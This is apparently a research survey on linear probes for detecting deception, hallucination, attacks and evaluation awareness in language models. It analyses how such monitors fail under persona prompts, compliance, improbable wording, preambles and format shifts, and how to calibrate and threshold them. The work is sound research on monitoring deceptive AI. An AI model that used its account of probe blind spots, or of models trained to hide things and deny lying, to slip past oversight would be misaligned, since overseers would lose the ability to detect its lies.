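Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a similar reversal and tested one simpler explanation for it. They fitted a direction to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers, then applied it to responses they had written themselves, some carrying out a harmful task and others a harmless one. The harmful responses normally scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones, but they scored 1.15 higher when a prompt told the model to play an evil character.

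To test whether the words alone could explain this, the researchers fitted a second probe on vectors from a separate text-embedding model. This probe also scored harmful responses lower in the normal case, by 3.23. With the evil character, the difference shrank to 1.01 but didn't reverse. This suggests that the direction in Gemma measures what the current character prefers. The comparison is imperfect because the embedding model may be worse at capturing what the evil character would want.

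A change of setting doesn't always reverse a direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a truth probe fitted on plain statements to other statements inside a chat template. The scores shifted, but the direction still separated true from false, so the researchers compared scores within each setting and ignored their absolute level. They also warn that a truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. This could matter in the conversations Lampinen and colleagues studied, where another claim to be conscious becomes more likely after a model has made such claims for several turns.

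Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested only a few conversations, and asking a question may change the role the model plays. They don't know what mechanism causes the reversals. They also read activations after supplying the answer, so those activations can't have influenced the model's choice of that answer.

They therefore ran a separate experiment at the token just before the answer. They found a direction there that predicted whether the model would say "yes" or "no", and added it to the activations. With no earlier conversation, this made the model more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, the effect reversed for questions about chakras, and the model became more likely to say "no". After the consciousness conversation, the effect on related questions stayed broadly the same.

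## Text the model wrote and text written for it

Generating a text does not itself change the activations, so the author can affect a probe's score only through the choice of words. Sometimes the effect is very large. The Fanatic's score, for example, fell by almost 10 when Haralambiev replaced its thought with one he had written. In other cases the effect is hard to see. Lampinen and colleagues found similar reversals whether or not Gemma had written its side of a conversation.

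Text written for the model may contain words the model would rarely choose, break instructions it would have followed, or differ in style from its own writing. If one of these differences correlates with the label in the calibration set, the probe can learn that difference instead of the property it is meant to detect.

### Improbable words and foreign style

The surprise of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token just before reading it. A token with a probability of 90% has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6.

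G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that Llama-3.1-70B's activations represent surprise. Pushing the activations towards higher surprise made the model less certain about the next token. They also had five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more certain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. This difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and clear in models with about 70 billion, so results from small models may understate the effect of authorship.

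Surprise can reverse a probe's ranking. Suppose, in a toy example, that a false statement lowers the score by 1 and each unit of surprise lowers it by another 1.

| Prompt | Statement | Surprise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | true | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| ordinary | false | 4.6 | −5.6 |
| "play a flat-earther" | true | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| "play a flat-earther" | false | 0.1 | −1.1 |

The probe ranks the ordinary statements correctly and the flat-earther's in reverse, although it does respond to truth. Moving the threshold can't fix this.

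Authorship may also change where the model stores information. G. and Lindsey gave one model conversations in the same format, with the assistant's turns written either by that model or by a smaller one. The directions that tracked surprise and uncertainty in one case were nearly perpendicular to those in the other, though the smaller model's answers probably also differed in quality. Nobody has shown that directions for truth or deception rotate in the same way.

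Style can mislead even a detector that uses only text, not activations. *Lost in Speech* (2026) tested text classifiers trained on true articles written by people and false ones written by a language model. When another model rewrote true articles without changing the facts, the share that one classifier flagged rose from 35% to 100%. A second classifier relied less on style and flagged only 59% of the rewritten articles. Language models can also detect differences in style. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that a mismatch in style mainly affects whether a model, when asked, says that it didn't write text in its turn.

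### Sampled and synthetic hallucinations

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether probes transfer between the two kinds of text in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*. They fitted probes to detect hallucinations, here meaning claims that a source text in the prompt doesn't support. The model, Llama-2-13B, had to summarise news articles, reply in a conversation using a given fact, or describe a restaurant from a list of attributes.

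For each task, the researchers collected answers sampled from Llama and synthetic examples based on answers written by people. For the synthetic summaries, people edited errors into the answer. For the other two tasks, the researchers kept the answer unchanged and edited the source. For example, one reply called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, and they changed the source to call him one of the least well known.

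The table reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of hallucinations that the probe flags).

| Task | Fitted on | F1 on sampled answers | F1 on synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | sampled | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| News summaries | synthetic | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Conversation | sampled | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Conversation | synthetic | 0.83 | 0.95 |
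| Restaurants | sampled | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Restaurants | synthetic | 0.71 | 0.99 |

Probes fitted on synthetic examples scored higher on other synthetic examples than on text the model wrote. The restaurant probe's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.71, the same as random guessing at the best rate. Random guessing scored 0.79 on the conversations and 0.43 on the summaries, so the conversation probe was only slightly better than guessing, while the summary probe still detected something useful.

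The 0.17 is the most dramatic figure, but it is hard to interpret. Half of the synthetic summaries contained hallucinations, so an F1 of 0.17 means the probe caught only about 9% to 19% of them. F1 depends on a threshold, so an offset in the probe's scores could have caused this even if its direction was still good. CH-Wang and colleagues also suggest that the annotators of the sampled summaries followed different instructions from the people who made the synthetic set.

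Authorship alone can't explain the pattern. For conversations and restaurants, probes fitted on Llama's answers worked well on people's answers. The researchers also fitted probes on the activations of a smaller and a larger Llama model as they processed the 13B model's answers, and found no significant difference in performance. The more likely problem is that the synthetic examples contained different errors from the ones Llama makes.

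Later work supports this. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) fitted probes on five models to detect invented names, dates and citations. Each probe also included small trained changes to its model. On another model's answers, a probe's AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. Changing the format lowered AUROC more. On long answers, simpler linear probes fitted on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes fitted on long ones.

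*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) went further and used only models that had written none of the answers they read. Its linear probes average the reading model's activations over each answer. AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894 across four reading models, and leaving one of the six answer-writing models out of the calibration set lowered it by at most about 0.02.

The same probes transferred unevenly to another benchmark, HaluEval, with an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, classes HaluEval as synthetic because its hallucinations were generated on purpose. It warns that good results on such data may not carry over to mistakes models make naturally.

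Whether the model wrote the text may matter more for detecting lies than for detecting hallucinations. Any model that reads well can compare an answer with its source, so a hallucination probe can work on a model that didn't write the answer. But whether a false answer is a lie depends on what the speaker believed, and a model reading someone else's lie may have no reason to represent what the speaker believed.

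### Fifteen personas that deny facts

von Klinski and colleagues tested lie detectors on falsehoods that the probed models had written themselves. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B short system prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The 15 personas included a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*.

They built the dataset as follows:

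1. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote yes/no questions on which a persona would contradict the facts, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set.
2. Each model answered every question in one sentence, once as a helpful assistant and once as the persona.
3. Llama 3.3 70B judged every pair of answers, including its own, checking that the assistant's answer was true and the persona's clearly false. The researchers kept a question only if the answers from all three models passed.
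4. The first author checked the remaining questions and answers by hand.

This left 1,486 questions, each with two answers from three models, or 8,916 answers in total.

The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the persona. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a false claim can harm a user whether or not the model was playing a role. Other definitions are also reasonable. A probe that follows the persona's beliefs would fail these tests even if it measured exactly what it was meant to.

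They evaluated eight earlier linear probes, which differ mainly in their calibration texts. The Marks/Bürger Truth probe uses plain true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. Goldowsky-Dill RepE uses true scientific facts, each placed once after an instruction to be honest and once after one to be dishonest. Cundy DolusChat uses truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt. The eight also include Anthropic's two-text probe and a probe by Cooney and colleagues that involves asking the model whether it lied.

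In the first test, each answer stays under the system prompt that produced it, so the model is tested only on text it wrote. But true answers always follow the assistant prompt and false ones always follow a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score just by recognising persona prompts.

The second test puts both answers under the persona prompt, so the prompt no longer predicts the label. The model wrote the true answer under a different prompt, so in this test the true answer is supplied text. An extra test puts both answers under the assistant prompt, which makes the false answer the supplied one.

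These are the average AUROCs over the 15 personas for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Each under its own prompt | Both under persona prompt | Both under assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Cundy DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| Cooney "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| MacDiarmid (Anthropic's two texts) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
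| von Klinski's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

Several probes that scored well in the first test fell below chance in the second, where they tended to rate the true answer as the lie. The failures were often worse on the Gemma models. One earlier probe fell from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3, and the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 1.000 to 0.171 on Gemma 4.

These drops can't be attributed to authorship. The false answers have the same prompt and words in both tests, so their activations are the same. The change comes entirely from the true answers, which simultaneously move to a new prompt, become less probable and stop fitting the instructions. The first test also lets a probe score well by recognising the prompt, so part of the drop may come from losing that shortcut.

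The extra test shows that probes don't always perform worse on supplied text. Over all the probes, including the new one and an adapted version of an old one, AUROC averaged 0.778 in the first test, 0.676 in the second and 0.798 in the extra one. But that result isn't reassuring either, because under the assistant prompt the false answer is also the improbable one, so a probe that only measured improbability would score well. Isolating the effect of authorship would require comparing true answers that the persona wrote with true answers supplied under the same prompt.

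### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues built three more test sets to find out what the earlier probes had learned. In each set, a property that normally accompanies true statements accompanies false ones instead.

**Likelihood.** Models usually assign true answers a higher probability than false ones. In the persona dataset, the true answer in a pair was more likely 83% of the time. To reverse this, the researchers wrote a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer and filled in many earlier rounds with wrong answers. When the next question is whether 11 is a prime number, "No" is far more likely than "Yes". The average log-likelihoods in this set correspond to probabilities of about 99.9% for the wrong answer and 1.2% for the right one.

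**Persona belief.** A system prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It also says the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief.

The prompt asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", does not comply with that rule, but the false answer, "[11]", does.

| Probe (Llama 3.3 70B) | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
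|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Cundy DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Cooney "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| MacDiarmid (Anthropic's two texts) | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| von Klinski's new probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance was the most common problem. On Llama, every earlier probe scored below chance on it except one based on the question "Are you being deceptive?", which ranked answers backwards in several other tests. The probes apparently score answers that follow instructions as honest, which would make them unreliable on a model that lies because someone told it to.

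The three properties are hard to separate completely. A model that follows formatting rules will also assign "(13)" a low probability, so the compliance test partly tests likelihood. Still, Marks/Bürger Truth scored 0.982 on likelihood and 0.070 on compliance, so the two tests can't be measuring the same thing.

These confounds also don't explain every failure. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain. The probe may also be following the persona's point of view. A flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round might well count that as a lie. The Nora test doesn't rule this out, because it describes a private belief without having the model argue for it.

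### Calibration texts that break the link

The new probe is calibrated on simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. Some are plain, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and the same sentence with "South Africa". Others are negated, so the true statement is the one with "not".

The important addition is a set of forced-opposite questions. In one, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supply both answers, labelling "Yes" as honest and "No" as deceptive. When choosing between the two, all three models put more than 99% of the probability on the false answer. A probe that relied on likelihood or compliance would get every such pair wrong, so fitting moves the probe's direction away from both.

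People wrote or arranged all of these calibration texts, yet the probe had an AUROC of 0.980 on answers that Llama wrote. A direction found using only supplied text can therefore work on self-generated text. In the forced-opposite questions, the model would have written the lie rather than the truth, which is the reverse of most calibration sets.

The researchers made the changes one after another, starting from Marks/Bürger Truth, to see which ones mattered on Llama:

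| Version of the probe | Each under its own prompt | Both under persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, read at the last token of the statement | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end-of-turn token instead | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat template added | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Chemical elements added | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

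Moving the reading position to the end-of-turn token, the marker that closes the model's answer, produced the largest gain on the persona tests. This token is the same in every text, so differences between final words no longer interfere with the reading. But it appears only when the answer is finished, so a probe that reads it can't be used to stop a lie halfway through.

Putting the statements into a chat template made almost no difference once the probe read the end-of-turn token. The forced-opposite questions fixed the compliance problem and raised both persona scores by about 0.08 to 0.09. The new probe's perfect scores on the confound tests are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers designed its calibration set with those confounds in mind. Its results on the personas are more convincing, and it scored at least 0.900 on both main tests for all three models. Fictional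 worlds were generally the hardest, and on Gemma 3 the probe scored only 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard when both answers followed the wizard's prompt.

A probe calibrated on a model's own text can still do poorly on other text the model generates. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared detectors fitted on a model's own answers with detectors fitted on DolusChat, a fixed dataset. Both kinds had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 on lies the prompt had asked for. On lies the model told without being asked, the detectors fitted on its own answers scored 0.61 for an 8B model and 0.72 for a 70B model, while those fitted on DolusChat scored 0.54 and 0.53. Fitting on the model's own answers helped, especially with the larger model, but whether the prompt had asked for the lie mattered more.

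### Asking the model afterwards whether it lied

Another way to deal with differences in wording is to add the same question after every answer and apply the probe there. The probe then reads a token that has the same role in every conversation, whoever wrote the text before it.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, took probes fitted on single statements and tested them on conversations that no model had generated. The probes worked well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly when small talk followed the lie. Ending every conversation with a request to check it for lies greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations. An unrelated request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit comes simply from having a standard ending.

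They centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which removes any constant offset, so their results are only about the direction. A monitor given a single new conversation can't centre it this way and would need another way to set its zero point.

Cooney and colleagues fitted their "Did you lie?" probe on text the model wrote. The procedure was:

1. Tell the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it.
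2. Ask which country a famous city is in, keeping only questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.
3. Ask whether it lied in its last message, and let it reply.
4. Discard cases where an honest model falsely confesses.
5. Fit the probe on the activation at the "yes" or "no" of that reply.

The data must include liars who deny lying. If every liar answered "yes" and every honest model answered "no", the probe could separate the two classes by the answer alone. Because some liars also answer "no", the probe has to find some other difference.

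The probe that reads a model's reply to a follow-up question had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 on ordinary models prompted to lie about trivia. On the 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something, its median fell to 0.65, compared with 0.52 for their other deception probe, which reads the answer itself. Both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these 13 models, so the follow-up question didn't improve the ranking. The higher accuracy seems to come from a threshold that stayed in a more useful place, perhaps because the probe always reads a reply to the same question.

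Fine-tuning seems to have caused much of the decline. When the researchers used a prompt instead of training to make a model hide the user's gender, the follow-up probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. They had fitted a new probe for every trained model, so an outdated direction from the original model can't explain the decline. The training may have changed how the model represents its own lies, or taught it to deny things automatically.

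*Telling FIBS* also reads probes on a follow-up, but supplies the follow-up text instead of letting the model write it. One of its tests gets a model to write falsehoods without telling it to lie. The researchers keep only multiple-choice questions that the model answers the same way ten times out of ten, then add a hint that pushes it towards a different answer. The consistent answers are good evidence of what the model believed before the hint, but the hint could also persuade the model, which would make its new answer a mistake rather than a lie.

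## Making calibration prompts resemble the model's output

Researchers can add the same neutral preamble before every answer, as well as the same follow-up question after it. The preamble is useful when live output contains something the calibration texts lack, such as a written thought. It can correct a badly placed threshold, but it may also change the probe's direction.

### What a shared preamble does

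The average activation of a class can be written as a sum of four parts:

average = base + class part + preamble part + interaction

The class part depends only on whether the texts are honest or deceptive, and the preamble part depends only on the preamble. The interaction is any extra effect the preamble has on one class but not the other.

If both classes have the same preamble, subtracting one average from the other removes the base and the preamble part:

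*w* = difference between the class parts + difference between the interactions

A threshold of 0.5 lies at the midpoint between the two averages, which still contains the whole preamble part. A preamble can therefore move the threshold a long way, but it changes the direction only through the interaction.

| Calibration texts | Deceptive average | Honest average | *w* | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
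| No preamble | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Preamble without interaction | (5, 3) | (7, 3) | (2, 0) | (6, 3) |
| Preamble with interaction | (5, 5) | (7, 3) | (2, −2) | (6, 4) |

Suppose the model writes a thought before each live answer, and this adds (5, 3) to every activation. Deceptive output is at (5, 3) and honest output is at (7, 3). A probe fitted without a preamble scores them 2.5 and 3.5, so it flags nothing. Adding a preamble to the calibration prompts that shifts activations by the same amount brings the scores back to 0 and 1 and leaves the probe's direction unchanged.

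This works only to the extent that the preamble resembles the real thought. If the thought adds (20, 3) instead of (5, 3), every score is still 7.5 too high.

In the last row, the preamble clashes with deceptive answers, and this interaction adds 2 to the second number. The direction turns by 45°, so the probe now partly measures the clash. Deceptive live output at (5, 3), which contains no clash, scores 0.5, exactly the threshold. Output at (5, −1) scores 1.5, higher than the average honest calibration text, although its first number is typical of deception. Adding more texts with the same preamble would only make the estimate of this turned direction more precise.

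### Shared text can turn a truth direction

Such interactions occur in real models. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted truth probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They then fitted probes on the same statements with "Is the following correct?" before each one and "Answer:" after it. They subtracted the average activation before fitting each probe, so a constant offset can't explain any change in direction.

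In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were almost perpendicular for simple facts about cities. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the change wasn't just noise from refitting.

The controls help to locate the cause:

- With the question before the statement but no "Answer:" after it, the direction stayed close to the original.
- Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference.
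- Replacing the question with "Green table running bright." but keeping "Answer:" also turned the direction, though less than the real question did.

Much of the change therefore seems to depend on reading the activation after a cue added at the end of the statement. Text placed before the statement had little effect by itself, which is mildly reassuring about preambles. But the nonsense sentence and the question had different effects when the same cue was added, so a preamble's content can matter too.

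A rotated probe direction isn't always worse. Probes fitted on sums with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts about cities when the statements were presented alone, but their mean AUROC on those facts was 0.96 with any of the general instructions to judge truth.

### "I must answer truthfully"

Haralambiev put this thought before both the honest and the deceptive answers in the Fanatic's calibration texts. The thought is the same in both classes, but "Yes, I am being honest" fits well after it, while "No, I am lying" seems to contradict it. The fitted direction may therefore partly encode whether the answer agrees with the thought.

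The size of this effect is hard to guess because the answers labelled deceptive are also confessions, and "Yes, I deceived the user" could be a truthful reply. The interaction might vary between questions or partly cancel out.

If the direction encodes agreement, the Fanatic's high scores are less surprising. During reinforcement learning, Haralambiev penalised the model for thoughts and answers that didn't fit together, such as a helpful thought before a hostile answer. He wanted the model to integrate the belief, but the penalty also trained it to write coherent text. A probe that tracks coherence could score such text as very "honest" whatever the model believes.

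This explanation is incomplete because the probe read the Fanatic's output at the "Answer:" marker, before the model had written an answer that could contradict its thought. The direction would have to respond to something already present there, such as how well the thought fits the question or how predictable the text is. Predictability would also fit the Fanatic's low score after the hand-written thought if the model gave that thought a lower probability than its own, but nobody has tested this.

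If two calibration texts contain the same question and the same thought, their activations are identical until the answers begin, so a probe fitted at the marker would have found no difference between them. Haralambiev must therefore have taken the calibration activations from later tokens. The neutral thought made the format of the calibration texts more like the model's output, but the activations were still read at different positions in calibration and in use.

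His earlier training runs don't separate belief from format either. An earlier Fanatic, which was hostile about every sensitive topic, had an average score of 5.89, and the probe also failed to detect it. The matching earlier Liar scored 0.31, and the probe flagged it 97% of the time. In all four models, a high score goes with writing a thought.

A simple ablation would help. It would fit the probe on the same seven questions with four different thoughts:

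| Thought in both classes | What it would show |
|---|---|
| None | whether the thought matters at all |
| An irrelevant thought of the same length | the effect of having a thought that promises nothing |
| "I must answer truthfully." | the original result |
| Thoughts the Fanatic wrote itself | the effect of matching its real wording and length |

This comparison needs no new training and only 56 short texts if each condition uses one thought. All four probes should score the same recorded activations, from both the Fanatic's own text and the hand-written text. If the probe calibrated with the irrelevant thought also scored the Fanatic's own text at about 10, the promise to be truthful could not be the main cause of that score. If the score fell to around 1 or below, the case for belief would be much weaker.

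The ablation should also include the length of each *w*. A thought that makes the two classes look more alike shortens *w*, which magnifies any offset along it. The neutral thought could therefore have raised the Fanatic's scores without changing the direction of *w*.

### Adding the same text at the end

Unlike a preamble, text placed after the answer can carry information about the answer, because the model processes that text with the answer already in context.

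In the experiments by Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, the closing request to check for lies works this way. It helped in both models they tested, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, even on topics left out of the calibration set. Fitting the probes on short conversations instead of single statements had not fixed their failure on longer conversations.

They suspected that small talk draws the model's attention away from the lie and that the request brings it back. That can't be the whole explanation, because the unrelated request to count letters helped too.

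The request also had a cost. Transfer between the different kinds of short conversation became slightly worse in some cases.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI tested a similar method called prompted probing. They asked a version of GPT-4o a question about a passage, such as whether it contained violence, and read the activation just before the model's reply. This improved probes most when labelled data was scarce or the test texts differed from the calibration texts.

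Their template also put whole conversations, as plain text, inside a single user message. This makes the format consistent, but it changes what the probe measures. The model now reads its own answer as a passage to judge, so the probe measures that judgement instead of the model's state while writing. That may be fine for finding violent text, but it is more doubtful for deception, where it matters what the model knew as it wrote.

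#### Which part of the closing text helps

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared closing texts of similar length on prompts containing attacks or harmful requests. They left each benchmark out of the calibration set when testing on it. The table shows how many points each text changed the AUROC of a probe that reads the last token, compared with no added text.

| Closing text | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
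|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 |

Asking the model to classify the input helped even when the classes were just "A" and "B". Naming the real classes added little to the ranking, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it raised Llama's detection rate by 19.6 percentage points, while "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4. A third model, Qwen3.5-9B, already had a high AUROC and gained little from any closing text.

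In Gemma, a shared ending may help by making the directions for different sources of attacks more similar. David and Fomin calculated a difference-in-means direction for each source. The average cosine between these directions was 0.18 without added text and 0.90 with a request to classify. A direction fitted on all but one source separated the remaining source's attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.74 without added text and about 0.93 with any of the closing texts, including the irrelevant one. In Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already at least 0.93 without added text.

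All of these inputs were user prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that the same endings would align directions between prompts and generated answers.

### Longer context can break a probe

Matching the calibration texts to the live output in length and surrounding text matters even when the extra text is meaningless. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, where Gemma 2 2B had to label online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening and so on. They fitted probes for these labels on activations at the end of the prompt, using 8,000 comments with a basic instruction.

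The researchers then adapted the prompt by rewriting the instruction, adding learned vectors to the input, or adding learned vectors to the attention in every layer. The probes' F1 fell from 0.77–0.83 under the basic instruction to 0.16–0.73 under the adapted prompts. Refitting the probes raised it to 0.74–0.80, so a linear probe could still recover the labels from the activations.

A probe's failure to transfer after adaptation doesn't show that the model has reorganised anything relevant to the task, such as how it represents toxicity. Padding the prompt to the same length, without trying to improve it, damaged the old probes similarly.

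Part of the damage to the probes' performance probably came from an offset in the activations. At layer 6, a single shift shared by all comments accounted for 95% to 98% of the squared change in activations, with padding giving the lowest share. At layer 18, the shared shift accounted for only 48% to 68%, so much of the change varied from comment to comment. F1 depends on a threshold, and Aleksandrov and colleagues didn't report AUROC for the probes, so their result doesn't distinguish a misplaced threshold from a wrong probe direction.

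If adding a neutral thought improves transfer, this is therefore weak evidence that the thought's wording mattered, because an irrelevant thought of the same length might work equally well.

### When format goes with the label

A shared preamble can't fix a calibration set whose two classes have different formats. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but the format of the tasks explained all of that accuracy.

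Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried to break such a link. Probes for whether a model is being tested usually learn from benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which look very different. She made two further sets, one of ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions and one of casual opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. These are the shares that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests:

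| Texts | Should count as a test | Fitted on the two usual sets | Fitted on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | yes | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a benchmark | yes | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | no | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests rewritten as benchmark questions | no | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual calibration set produced a probe that detected format. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two usual sets. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so layout mattered more than style.

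The success of the probe fitted on all four sets is less certain. Its test texts came from the same four collections as its calibration texts, so it may have learned to recognise each collection. A casual opening line also contains little evidence that anyone is testing the model. Testing the probe on a fifth collection would help settle this.

### Building a matched calibration set

These results suggest the following procedure:

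1. Collect some of the model's real output and note what comes before and after the planned reading position, including the template, the length of any thought and any marker.
2. Write pairs that differ only in the words that carry the label. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs, each with a single task framed once as a test and once as real use.
3. Vary each surface feature within both classes. Half of the honest answers might begin with "yes" and half with "no", with the same split among the deceptive ones, and likewise for long and short texts.
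4. Put the same preamble before both answers in a pair, but use different preambles for different pairs. If "I must answer truthfully" turns the direction one way and "I must answer falsely" turns it the other way, using both equally often reduces the effect. Some irrelevant thoughts and some of the model's own should be included too.
5. Read the calibration texts and the live output at tokens with the same role. If the probe will read a marker before the answer, the classes must already differ before that marker.
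6. Change one element at a time and compare each version with an irrelevant text of the same length.
7. Choose the final version using labelled output from the model, then test it once on output that played no part in the choice.

Step 6 is easy to get wrong. Sadeghi and Becker ran a control in which they removed an instruction from their steering prompts, but they also changed the space between question and answer to a line break. They acknowledge that the control can't separate the effects of the two changes.

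Some elements are not worth matching, such as the chat template for von Klinski and colleagues' probe. Step 6 would identify these elements, so no work is wasted on matching them.

Matching also ties the probe to one format. If a developer changes the instructions or lets the model think for longer, the preamble may no longer resemble the live output, and the developer has to refit and recheck the probe. In a preliminary test, David and Fomin found that closing texts tailored to one benchmark transferred poorly to other kinds of input, and that the best closing text depended on how the probe combined tokens.

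The more serious problem is trying many formats and keeping the one with the best result. Suppose ten formats all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and chance errors in a small test set have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear to have an AUROC of about 0.78 on average.

Some formats really are better than others, so trying several is reasonable. In the experiments by Natarajan and colleagues, the instruction pair mattered far more than the layer or the set of facts. But this sensitivity also makes it easier for a researcher to find a format that supports a favoured theory. Fresh test data corrects an inflated AUROC, but it doesn't help if the researcher chose the format because it made one model look honest and another deceptive. The researcher has to choose the format using texts whose labels don't depend on the theory, such as answers to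 questions where the model's knowledge is already established.

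## Setting a threshold for a stream of tokens

A probe that reads the end of a prompt gives one score. If it reads every token of a 500-token answer, it gives 500 scores, and any of them could cross the threshold by chance. Suppose a harmless token does so 0.1% of the time. If the scores were independent and one crossing were enough to flag an answer, the probe would flag this share of harmless answers:

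1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The probe would flag over 99% of harmless 5,000-token answers. To flag only 1% of harmless 500-token answers, it could give a false alarm on at most about one token in 50,000.

In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, because their activations draw on almost the same context. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token, a 500-token answer contains half a false alarm on average. If false alarms come in runs of ten, an answer contains 0.05 runs on average, so about 5% of answers contain one. A developer therefore can't work out from the per-token rate alone how many answers the probe will flag.

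The solution is to set the threshold on whole answers. A developer could collect 1,000 harmless answers of the kind and length the model normally writes, reduce each one to a single score, and put the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, which flags 1% of the sample. The true false-positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With a target of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on a single answer.

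This procedure needs no examples of deception. It also corrects for any constant offset between the calibration texts and the model's output, because the harmless answers contain the same offset. But it doesn't show how many deceptive answers the probe will catch.

### Turning many scores into one

There are several ways to combine the token scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

| Rule | Score for the whole answer | What it tends to miss |
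|---|---|---|
| Mean | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* | a short lie in a long answer |
| Maximum | the highest single score | weak evidence spread over many tokens |
| Rolling mean | the highest average over any *k* tokens in a row | a lie much shorter than *k* tokens |
| Attention-weighted mean | *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ | evidence at tokens with low weights |

The attention-weighted mean uses two directions. One gives each token a value *v*, like an ordinary probe score, and the other determines its weight *a*. The weights add up to 1, and the probe learns both directions from the calibration texts.

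The next table applies the rules to four made-up answers, with *k* = 10. Tokens not mentioned score 0. For the attention column, suppose the probe has learned to give each token of a short lie 20 times the weight of any other token.

| Answer | Mean | Maximum | Rolling mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 100 tokens, one of which scores 6 | 0.06 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Deceptive, 100 tokens, ten in a row score 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
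| Deceptive, 1,000 tokens, ten in a row score 4 | 0.04 | 4 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Deceptive, 100 tokens, all score 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

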